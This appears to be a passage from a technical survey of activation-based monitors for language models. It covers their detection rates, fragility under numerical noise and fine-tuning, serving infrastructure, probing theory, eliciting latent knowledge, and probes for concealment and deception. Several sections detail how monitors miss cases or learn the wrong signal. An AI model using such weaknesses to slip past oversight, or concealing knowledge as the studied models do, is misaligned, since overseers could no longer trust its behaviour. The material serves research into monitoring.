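| High-stakes input | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| | Joint | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| | Joint | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
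| Planted instruction | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 0.0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| | Joint | 0.799 | 0.0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Failed web task | Text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations helped in the first two settings. At the 5% budget, adding them to the text raised the share of high-stakes inputs caught by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and the share of refusals caught by 11 points (8 to 14). At the 10% budget the gains were smaller, and the gain for high-stakes inputs could be due to chance. Some of the refusal requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% budget was 8 points on requests that didn't. Activations added nothing for planted instructions. For web tasks, the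 joint reader had a higher AUROC than the text reader, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The gains over the text reader are hard to compare across settings because its strength varies. For high-stakes inputs, it was a simple word-based classifier, and a language model reading the same text might have closed much of the gap. For refusals, it also used three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, so that gain is more impressive.

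Gao also proves a limit on what activations can add. If the text reader sees everything that the primary network received, and the network's computation is deterministic, then h is a fixed function of that text. A text reader with unlimited capacity could therefore compute h itself and match any activation reader. Real text readers can't reproduce the network's computation so easily, so a gain from activations means that the network has already computed something that the text reader would have to compute again.

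AUROC is a poor guide to the practical size of the gain. On high-stakes inputs, the 26-point rise in detection came with an AUROC increase of only 0.018. The lead of at most 0.014 that Oldfield and colleagues found for a model's original activations could therefore matter more at a strict threshold than its size suggests. In their main comparison across four models, the lead in average precision, which depends more on the highest-scoring cases, was 0.01 to 0.04. But a much simpler signal from the original run, the difference between the model's scores for its two possible answers, did nearly as well as the full monitors. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the monitors.

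Other comparisons are also mixed. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used readers to stop agents early on attempts that were likely to fail. In one setting, an activation probe saved 41.6%, while a reader that used only the agent's visible behaviour saved 9.9%. Adding the behavioural features to the probe didn't improve it further, though these were features that took little compute, not a language model's judgement. *Telling FIBS* cites several studies in which probes matched or beat text monitors, but also one in which access to a model's internals didn't help an agent that audits other models.

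### When the scores became alarms

None of the readers met the standard Gao had set beforehand, which was to catch 80% of the targets at both budgets. The 80% figure is somewhat arbitrary, but the reasons the readers failed are informative.

For high-stakes inputs, there were only 69 harmless calibration cases, barely more than the minimum of 59, so the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest of their scores. At that threshold, the joint reader flagged only 0.7% of harmless inputs. A larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold, letting the reader catch more targets.

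For web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent calibration cases, too few for either budget, so the system never raised an alarm. Its false positive rate and detection rate were therefore both zero, even though its AUROC was 0.874.

A different problem appeared with the planted instructions. At the 10% budget, the activation reader flagged 14 of 75 cases with safe behaviour (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.17%. The test cases therefore seem to have differed from the calibration cases, even though both came from the same benchmark. False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of case. At the 5% budget, the text reader flagged 2.7% of safe cases overall but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging program Slack.

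In Gao's most striking example, a second activation reader, which averaged over all tokens instead of using the last one, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with unsafe behaviour at the 5% budget. The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate applies to cases in which the agent tried the same task ten times. This reader also raised no false alarms at either budget, so its thresholds were probably stricter than the test cases required. Still, an operator who chose it for its AUROC and followed this procedure would have missed all 38 cases.

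Training a reader for the false positive rates the operator can accept might help. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao optimized a reader's ranking of cases only at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% limit, where detection dropped from 71.9% to 57.4%, so it isn't yet dependable.

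### Numerical noise

A live server may produce slightly different activations from those the reader was trained on, even for the same text. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The precision of the number format also affects the rounding.

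Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much this affects probes. Khatri trained 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to recognise spam messages and the sentiment of film reviews, then tested them at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, using 32-bit numbers and two 16-bit formats, bf16 and fp16.

The noise barely affected probes that read the prompt. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts flipped, or about 1 in 1,300. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size flipped no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons. In bf16, changing the batch size moved the activations by about 1%, roughly eight times as much as in fp16. This is expected, because fp16 stores three more binary digits of each number, which makes it 2³ = 8 times as precise.

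In bf16, changing the batch size flipped only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the prompt, but it changed the model's first generated token in 2.1% of cases. A model selects each token from about 100,000, and the top two often have nearly equal scores. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. By token 20, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases.

A reader that monitors a reply as the model writes it can give different verdicts on two runs of the same prompt. At token 20, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs. The rate was 0.15% where the text had stayed the same and 12.9% where it had diverged. Flips in the two directions were about equally common, so accuracy changed by only 0.31 points.

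In these tests, the correct label depended only on the prompt, which was identical in both runs, so whenever the verdict flipped, one of the two verdicts was wrong. If a reader judges the reply instead, a flip may not be an error, because different replies may deserve different verdicts. In either case, an investigator who reruns a flagged conversation might not get the same alarm. Khatri suggests using software that gives the same results for every batch size, or processing the finished text again under fixed conditions before applying the reader.

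Spam and film reviews are fairly easy to classify, and production batches can be much larger than 16. Safety readers often classify harder cases with strict thresholds. More of their scores may lie close to the threshold, so their verdicts could flip more often.

### When the primary network changes

Fine-tuning the primary network, which trains it further on new examples, can harm a reader far more than quantization, which stores the network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes and then updated the models. Quantization lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

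Across all updates, probes that detect harmful requests again lost little AUROC (a median of 0.024), but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels by realigning the updated model's activations with the original ones, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

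None of this fine-tuning was aimed at the probes. A network trained under pressure from a reader may also stop matching it.

### Matching activations to requests

Even a well-calibrated reader needs access to the right activations. Many operators run language models on vLLM, an open-source engine that serves many users at once. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that gives access to important internal states that the standard version doesn't expose. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that also controls when each reader runs and what happens after an alarm.

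The main difficulty is that the engine mixes tokens from different requests in one pass. Each layer produces a table of activation vectors with one row per token, and the rows carry no names. Suppose that a pass contains three requests:

- Request A has a prompt of 8 tokens. The engine has processed 5 and now processes the other 3.
- Request B has a prompt of 4 tokens. The engine has processed 10 tokens and now processes one more.
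- Request C has a prompt of 6 tokens and has just arrived. The engine processes its first 2 tokens.

The library goes through the requests in order. A token's position is the number of tokens already processed plus its place within the new group, counting from 0. If the position is at least the prompt's length, the model generated the token.

| Row | Request | Position | Token from |
|---|---|---|---|
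| 0 | A | 5 | prompt |
| 1 | A | 6 | prompt |
| 2 | A | 7 | prompt |
| 3 | B | 10 | reply |
| 4 | C | 0 | prompt |
| 5 | C | 1 | prompt |

In the next pass, A needs only one row, so B moves up to row 1. If the engine also processes the rest of C's prompt, row 3 now belongs to C. A reader that kept using row 3 would attribute one user's request to another, so the library has to match rows to requests again on every pass.

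The reader must also receive the same quantity it was trained on. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer returns its latest contribution separately from the running total in the residual stream. Software that takes only the first of these would pass on the wrong vector without any error message. Khatri's library adds the two, and in a test the sum differed by at most 0.1% from the vectors that another engine produces.

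### Readers that wait and readers that queue

*Undercurrent* can run a reader inline or queued. The engine waits for an inline reader's output, which can stop the reply. A queued reader runs separately, so it doesn't normally slow the reply, but it can't stop or change it.

In vLLM, an inline reader can't stop a reply instantly. The engine finishes the current step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token appears. While the engine waits for one verdict, every other request in the batch waits too. The operator can set a time limit and choose whether the reply continues or stops when the reader exceeds it. Continuing suits readers that only check quality, but stopping is safer when an unchecked reply could do harm.

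A reader that takes activations from a queue can fall behind the model. Khatri tested this on a laptop with GPT-2, a small language model, and a reader that needed 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token. When the queue discarded activations it had no room for, generation ran at about its normal speed, but the reader processed only about half of the 1,008 activations. When the engine waited for space in the queue instead, the reader processed all of them, but generation slowed to less than half its normal speed. A false negative rate measured on complete data doesn't apply to a reader that misses half the activations.

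The readers needed little computation. Eight inline readers, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of the time GPT-2 took to generate one. The share would probably be higher on a graphics chip, where generation is much faster, but Khatri gives no measurements there.

*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) measured how running many readers at once affects a server. Its readers use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates an activation vector into a long list of features, most of which are zero. Each reader checks whether a few of these features are active, 3.8 on average, and combines the answers in a logical rule, such as "feature 1 or feature 2, but not feature 3". With 1,000 readers running at once in vLLM, the server kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed and 99.8% of the memory it uses to keep track of ongoing conversations.

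The readers averaged 80.5% accuracy over 24 tasks, compared with 81.7% for probes that used all 16,000 features. This is far too low for an alarm on rare events, because a reader with 80.5% accuracy that erred equally often on harmless and harmful requests would raise about 195,000 false alarms per million requests. Even if each reader were much more accurate, false alarms would still add up when many ran at once. If 1,000 readers each had a false positive rate of 0.01% and erred independently, 9.5% of harmless requests would set off at least one.

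## Whether the reader reports the state or works out the answer itself

A reader with few false alarms may be reporting an answer already present in the hidden state, or it may be computing the answer itself from other information there. The difference may not matter to an operator who only wants a dependable alarm, but it matters to anyone who infers from the alarm that the primary network has recognised an attack, because the reader may have computed that answer itself.

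### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Suppose a primary network processes two documents about a payment. One hidden unit, a, is 1 if the first document approves the payment and 0 if it doesn't, and another unit, b, does the same for the second document. The reader has to detect whether the documents disagree. The correct output is the exclusive-or of a and b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No unit in the primary network holds this value.

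A linear reader computes w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs "disagree" if the result is above 0. It needs w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0 to be right when only one document approves. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. It also needs w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 and c ≤ 0 to be right when both or neither approve, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so a linear reader gets at most three of the four cases right.

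A reader with two hidden units of its own, u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a + b − 1), gets all four combinations of a and b right with the score u − 2v.

| a, b | Disagree? | Linear score, a + b − 0.5 | u | v | Two-layer score, u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | no | 1.5 (wrong) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

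The primary network never compared the documents. The two-layer reader did.

If another primary network does compare them and stores the result in a third unit, a linear reader can copy that unit and be right every time. The linear reader's accuracy therefore distinguishes the two primary networks, while the two-layer reader scores 100% on both.

### The information argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between finding an answer and working it out. They measure what a hidden state h reveals about a label y by their mutual information:

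I(y; h) = H(y) − H(y | h).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(y | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If the four cases in the example are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the documents disagree, and none once a and b are known. Both primary networks therefore hold 1 bit of information about the disagreement.

In any network, a hidden state h is computed from the input x, so it can't hold more information about a label than x does. If no two inputs produce the same h, one could in principle recover x from h, so h can't hold less information either. In that case, a language model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar, or about harmful intent, as the text itself.

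Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate reader they can train, however complex. A reader's average loss on the true distribution of cases can't fall below H(y | h), so H(y) minus the loss gives a lower bound on the information h carries about y, and a reader with a lower loss gives a tighter bound.

They assumed that no two inputs share a hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the usual design of language model, under some conditions. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling in. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the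 distance isn't zero everywhere, and random starting weights therefore separate them with probability one. The researchers also show that any finite number of ordinary training steps preserves this.

The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes max(0, x), and it treats activations as exact numbers, although real computers round them. A vector of 5,120 16-bit numbers has at most 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more possible 5,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a stored vector. But this hardly seems to matter in practice, since the researchers found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models.

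They also recovered the exact prompt from the hidden states. Their algorithm tries tokens as the start of the prompt until one produces the recorded first vector, then keeps that token and repeats the search for the next position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes at most 10 million trials. The method needs every token's vector from one layer, which is what many readers receive. An output channel that carries these vectors therefore carries the user's full text, and operators should protect it as they would the text itself.

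The theorem settles whether information is present in the hidden states, but it also holds for an untrained model with random weights. By this measure, training a language model adds nothing to what its hidden states contain, which makes the question much less interesting.

### What a limited reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure of information that depends on the reader's abilities. They illustrate the need for it with intercepted, encrypted messages. In the standard theory, these are as informative as the plain text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they are useless to anyone who can't break the cipher.

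The researchers first fix a family V of allowed readers, such as all linear ones. The usable information that h provides about y is

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

A reader's loss is −log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(y | h) is the lowest average loss that any reader in V can reach with access to h, and H_V(y) is the lowest average loss without h. If V includes every possible reader, the difference H_V(y) − H_V(y | h) is the ordinary mutual information between h and y.

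| Hidden state | Allowed readers | Lowest loss without h | Lowest loss with h | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | linear | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| a, b | two-layer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| a, b and their exclusive-or | linear | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A linear reader minimizes its loss by giving both outputs a probability of 0.5 every time, so it extracts 0 bits from a and b. It can be right in three cases out of four, but the loss penalizes confident mistakes, and the increase on the fourth case cancels any reduction on the other three.

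Computation can create usable information, as decryption does, but it can't create mutual information. This explains why Alain and Bengio's linear probes did better on the later layers of an image network. Usable information is also better than mutual information for describing what training achieves.

The drawback is that every result depends on the choice of V. Linear readers are the usual choice, but a network may not store information in a linear form. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that even reading sentence structure requires squared terms. It proposes allowing only families of readers whose results stay stable when the same computation appears in different hidden coordinates. That would exclude readers powerful enough to learn almost anything, without limiting researchers to weighted sums.

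A linear reader can also fail because the designer chose an awkward label. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear readers couldn't recover which squares held black pieces and which held white ones, but they succeeded with the labels "own piece" and "opponent's piece". The network represented the board in a simple way, but the readers failed on "black" because it is an exclusive-or. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move or if it is white's turn, but not both.

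### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a reader can do by itself. Their readers took the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and assigned each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in all sentences. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. A reader can learn this only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the reader's selectivity:

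selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

| Reader | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so its high accuracy reveals little about ELMo. Shrinking the layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off units during training, didn't improve selectivity. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the reader with one large hidden layer scored slightly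 higher on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

Comparing selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear reader was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

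This works only if the random labels are consistent. If each example had its own random label, no reader could beat chance on new examples, however much it could memorise. Shuffling labels that way checks for flaws in the experiment, but it doesn't measure the reader's capacity.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal reader for a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. This objection is fair for grammar but weaker for safety readers, whose designers want to rule out a memorised list of suspicious words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels leave a reader nothing to find in the representation. Its own method reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test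 in the same study indicated the opposite.

Pimentel and colleagues prefer to keep the real labels and simplify the hidden state. They compared readers of BERT, another language model from 2018, with readers of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's, so the sentence context in BERT contributed only 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits.

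In theory, BERT can't do worse than a representation of the word alone, because its vector for a word in context also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 readers for each estimate and kept the best, but the results still fell short of what the theory predicts. They blame the limited training data. They acknowledge that hidden states may make information easier to extract, and they call for a proper way to measure how easy it is.

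Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are random. Their analysis splits a reader's loss into three parts:

loss = H(y) − I(y; h) + the reader's own error.

For the linear reader in the exclusive-or example, this gives 1 = 1 − 1 + 1. The loss alone can't show whether the information is missing or the reader is too weak to extract it.

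Control tasks have become standard, and Barez and colleagues include selectivity among the basic methods for studying language models. The better recent controls test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore assigns each position a random label, which all states at that position share. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of about 0.28 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. A comparable control for a reader that detects harmful requests would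 give each topic a fixed random label.

### Counting the bits a reader needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to extract a label. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With a trained reader, a label to which the reader gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 but only 0.07 for p = 0.95. Since Bob doesn't have the reader, Alice must also pay for transmitting it:

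description length = bits for the reader + bits for the labels.

A reader can be of any complexity, but it must perform well enough to justify that complexity. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance which readers to allow.

The researchers calculate the length in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to describe the reader's weights, and weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits. With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the examples without using a reader, and she and Bob then train identical readers on them. Alice uses her reader to compress the next batch of labels, and Bob uses his to decode it. They both retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, the readers learn it early and the remaining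 batches take few bits.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a reader that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 in the table contains ELMo's word vectors before the model has processed any context. The lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random | Online code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
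| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the reader was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 64% more bits to encode with the variational code. The variational code also removes units that the reader doesn't need. It left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers of the layer 0 reader for real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for random tags. When the researchers tried ten reader designs on layer 0, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion for eight of them, while description length led to the right one for all ten.

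They then compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. On grammatical tags in a larger dataset, a reader of the first layer reached 95.7% accuracy with the random copy and 97.8% with the trained model. The gap in variational code length was wider, at 273 thousand bits for the random copy and 209 thousand for the trained model. But description length was not always shorter with the trained model. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter with the random copy (54.3 against 56.8), while the online code was shorter with the trained model (55 against 65).

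Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but linear probes remain much more common. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives a practical reason. Its nonlinear probes were more accurate than its linear ones, but both showed the same differences between models and the same trends across layers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the preference for simple probes as disputed. Few researchers now seem to treat a reader's accuracy as meaningful without a baseline, but they have not settled which baseline to use.

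### Signals that agree during training

Limiting a reader's capacity doesn't guarantee that it reads the intended signal. Suppose a primary network stores a, b and their exclusive-or in separate units, and b is 0 in every training example. The units for a and the exclusive-or then always hold the same value, so the reader can fit the labels by using either one. When b is 1, the two units hold opposite values.

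This could be a practical problem. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Samuel Marks's observation that language models commonly contain directions that represent exclusive-ors. The study also suggests why probes often work anyway. In its small test network, the weight vector needed to read the exclusive-or was about 2.4 times as long as the one needed to read *a* alone (calculated from the printed weights). Training usually penalises large weights, so it would favour *a*. This is only a tendency in a toy model, and other networks could store the two signals differently.

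*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that some linear probes trained to separate true from false statements had learned the wrong signal. The training statements were all without "not", and from layer 4 onwards the probes were nearly perfect on such statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they consistently rated true statements as false and false ones as true. They had presumably learned whether the things named in a statement belong together, which matches truth only in statements without "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

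An AUROC of 0 is easy to notice if someone tests the reader on negated statements, but the problem is harder when nobody can label the cases where the two signals differ.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, sets out this problem. Its example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera's recordings and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge from the predicted video whether the outcome is good, and the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos they would approve.

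A plan too complicated for people to follow could let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. The researchers therefore add a "reporter", a reader that takes the predictor's internal computation as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

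The reporter needs training labels, which come from people who watched the videos. They can label only situations that they understand. At least two different reporters fit such labels perfectly:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports whether that position is inside the vault.
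- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | What really happened | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: nothing happens | The diamond is there | yes | yes |
| In training: a thief takes it in full view | It is gone | no | no |
| After training: a thief hides the theft from the camera | It is gone | no | yes |

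Both reporters have the same loss on the training data, so nothing in the data favours the translator. If the people who label the videos sometimes make mistakes, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes, while the translator's correct answers are counted as errors.

The simulator is a reader that works out the answer itself. Keeping the reader small would help prevent this only if the primary network doesn't already represent people's beliefs. A language model trained on human writing and human ratings is likely to represent them, and a linear probe could then read the human's opinion as easily as the truth.

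Another idea is to detect the simulator from the reporter's activations. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe proposals to train an extra model to predict human behaviour from these activations. If the extra model succeeds, the reporter probably contains a model of people. The test may be hard to interpret, because an honest reporter's answers also help to predict what people believe whenever people are right.

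Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe a plausible way it would fail. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the problem and proves impossibility results. Such proofs can rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often readers of actual models pick the wrong signal.

### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

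To measure this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should accept 34 + 21 = 65 and reject 34 + 21 = 55.

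The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the model's answer is always the truth, so a probe could learn to read either. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the model's answer is the truth when Alice is present and the opposite when Bob is. The answer is therefore the exclusive-or of the truth and Bob's presence, which creates the same ambiguity as in the previous example. The probes mostly followed the truth, especially in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's answer.

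The main test resembles the vault most closely. The probes trained on Alice's easiest questions and then had to answer Bob's hardest ones. The researchers measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe that has learned Bob's labels sets the floor, with an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on the truth with Alice sets the ceiling, at 0.87. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. When probes didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best ones recovered 89%.

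The missing quarter arose because the probe had trouble finding the truth without any labels from Bob's prompts, not because the information was missing. When the researchers trained a probe directly on the truth in Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 even at the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 with Alice. The truth was therefore still readable while the model was giving Bob's wrong answers.

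Probes that need almost no labels didn't solve the problem. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. It rarely followed the model's wrong answers, but it recovered only 54% of the gap. Training it on all the questions, including those nobody could have labelled, lowered that figure to 15%.

These experiments are encouraging, but they were easier than the vault case in some respects. The models had learned the correct answers before light fine-tuning added Bob's mistakes. When the researchers instead adjusted all the weights, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% (averaged over all models except the largest). Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules. A reader that simulates human beliefs would have to reproduce something far more complex, and the tests don't show whether a probe trained on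 human labels would find that signal first.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without reading the truth. They recorded the outputs of probes from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions with an unusual pattern of outputs. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on the three datasets where the models' answers for Alice and Bob differed least, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting the name. But Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many more detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found none that worked for all models and tasks.

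### Newer tests

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models that play people from earlier eras, and acknowledges that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. But a probe that separates what people of the era believed from what they thought false points at almost a right angle to the truth probe, so the two signals are at least distinct in those models.

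*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to detect when a model conceals an answer to a multiple-choice question. The probe scores how strongly the model recognises each option, and the detector subtracts the score of the option that the model chose from the highest score:

D = highest recognition score − score of the chosen option.

Suppose options A to D score 2.1, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. If the model answers B, the difference between the highest score and the score of its answer is 1.8, which suggests that it recognised A and gave a different answer. If it answers A, the difference is 0. The difference is also small when the model recognises none of the options, so a model that doesn't know the answer doesn't look like one that is concealing it.

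Text alone can also expose hidden knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got their best results by writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

The lie detector learns its direction from an earlier version of the same model answering honestly, so it doesn't need labels from the model under suspicion. This makes it suitable for checking whether someone has tampered with a model, or whether a model has really lost knowledge its developers tried to remove. It doesn't help with the vault, because the predictor has no earlier version that could report thefts people can't see.

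## What readers have found in language models, and whether the models use it

Even a reader that computes nothing itself may find information that the primary network doesn't use, as in the four-unit example. Suppose a network's hidden state is (s, c) and its output is s. A reader with weights (0, 1) recovers c perfectly, but deleting c doesn't change the network's output.

### Removal and steering

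Researchers have two main ways to change a hidden state along a chosen direction. Let u be a vector of length 1. Removal subtracts the part of h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

Steering adds u with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αu.

The table applies both tests to the hidden state (0.9, 0.6), with α = 2.

| Direction u | Original output | Output after removal | Output after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
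| (0, 1), which carries c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (1, 0), which carries s | 0.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

Removing the direction a reader has found for a property can change a network's output even if the network doesn't use that property. If s and c are always equal in the reader's training data, the reader can recover c equally well by giving both units equal weight, which gives u = (0.71, 0.71). Removing this direction from (0.9, 0.9) leaves (0, 0), so the output falls to 0 even though the network never used c.

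Removal can also miss information that a network uses, because the same information may lie along many directions and deleting only one might change very little. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) removed directions one after another and found between 20 and nearly 100 that encode deception, depending on the model.

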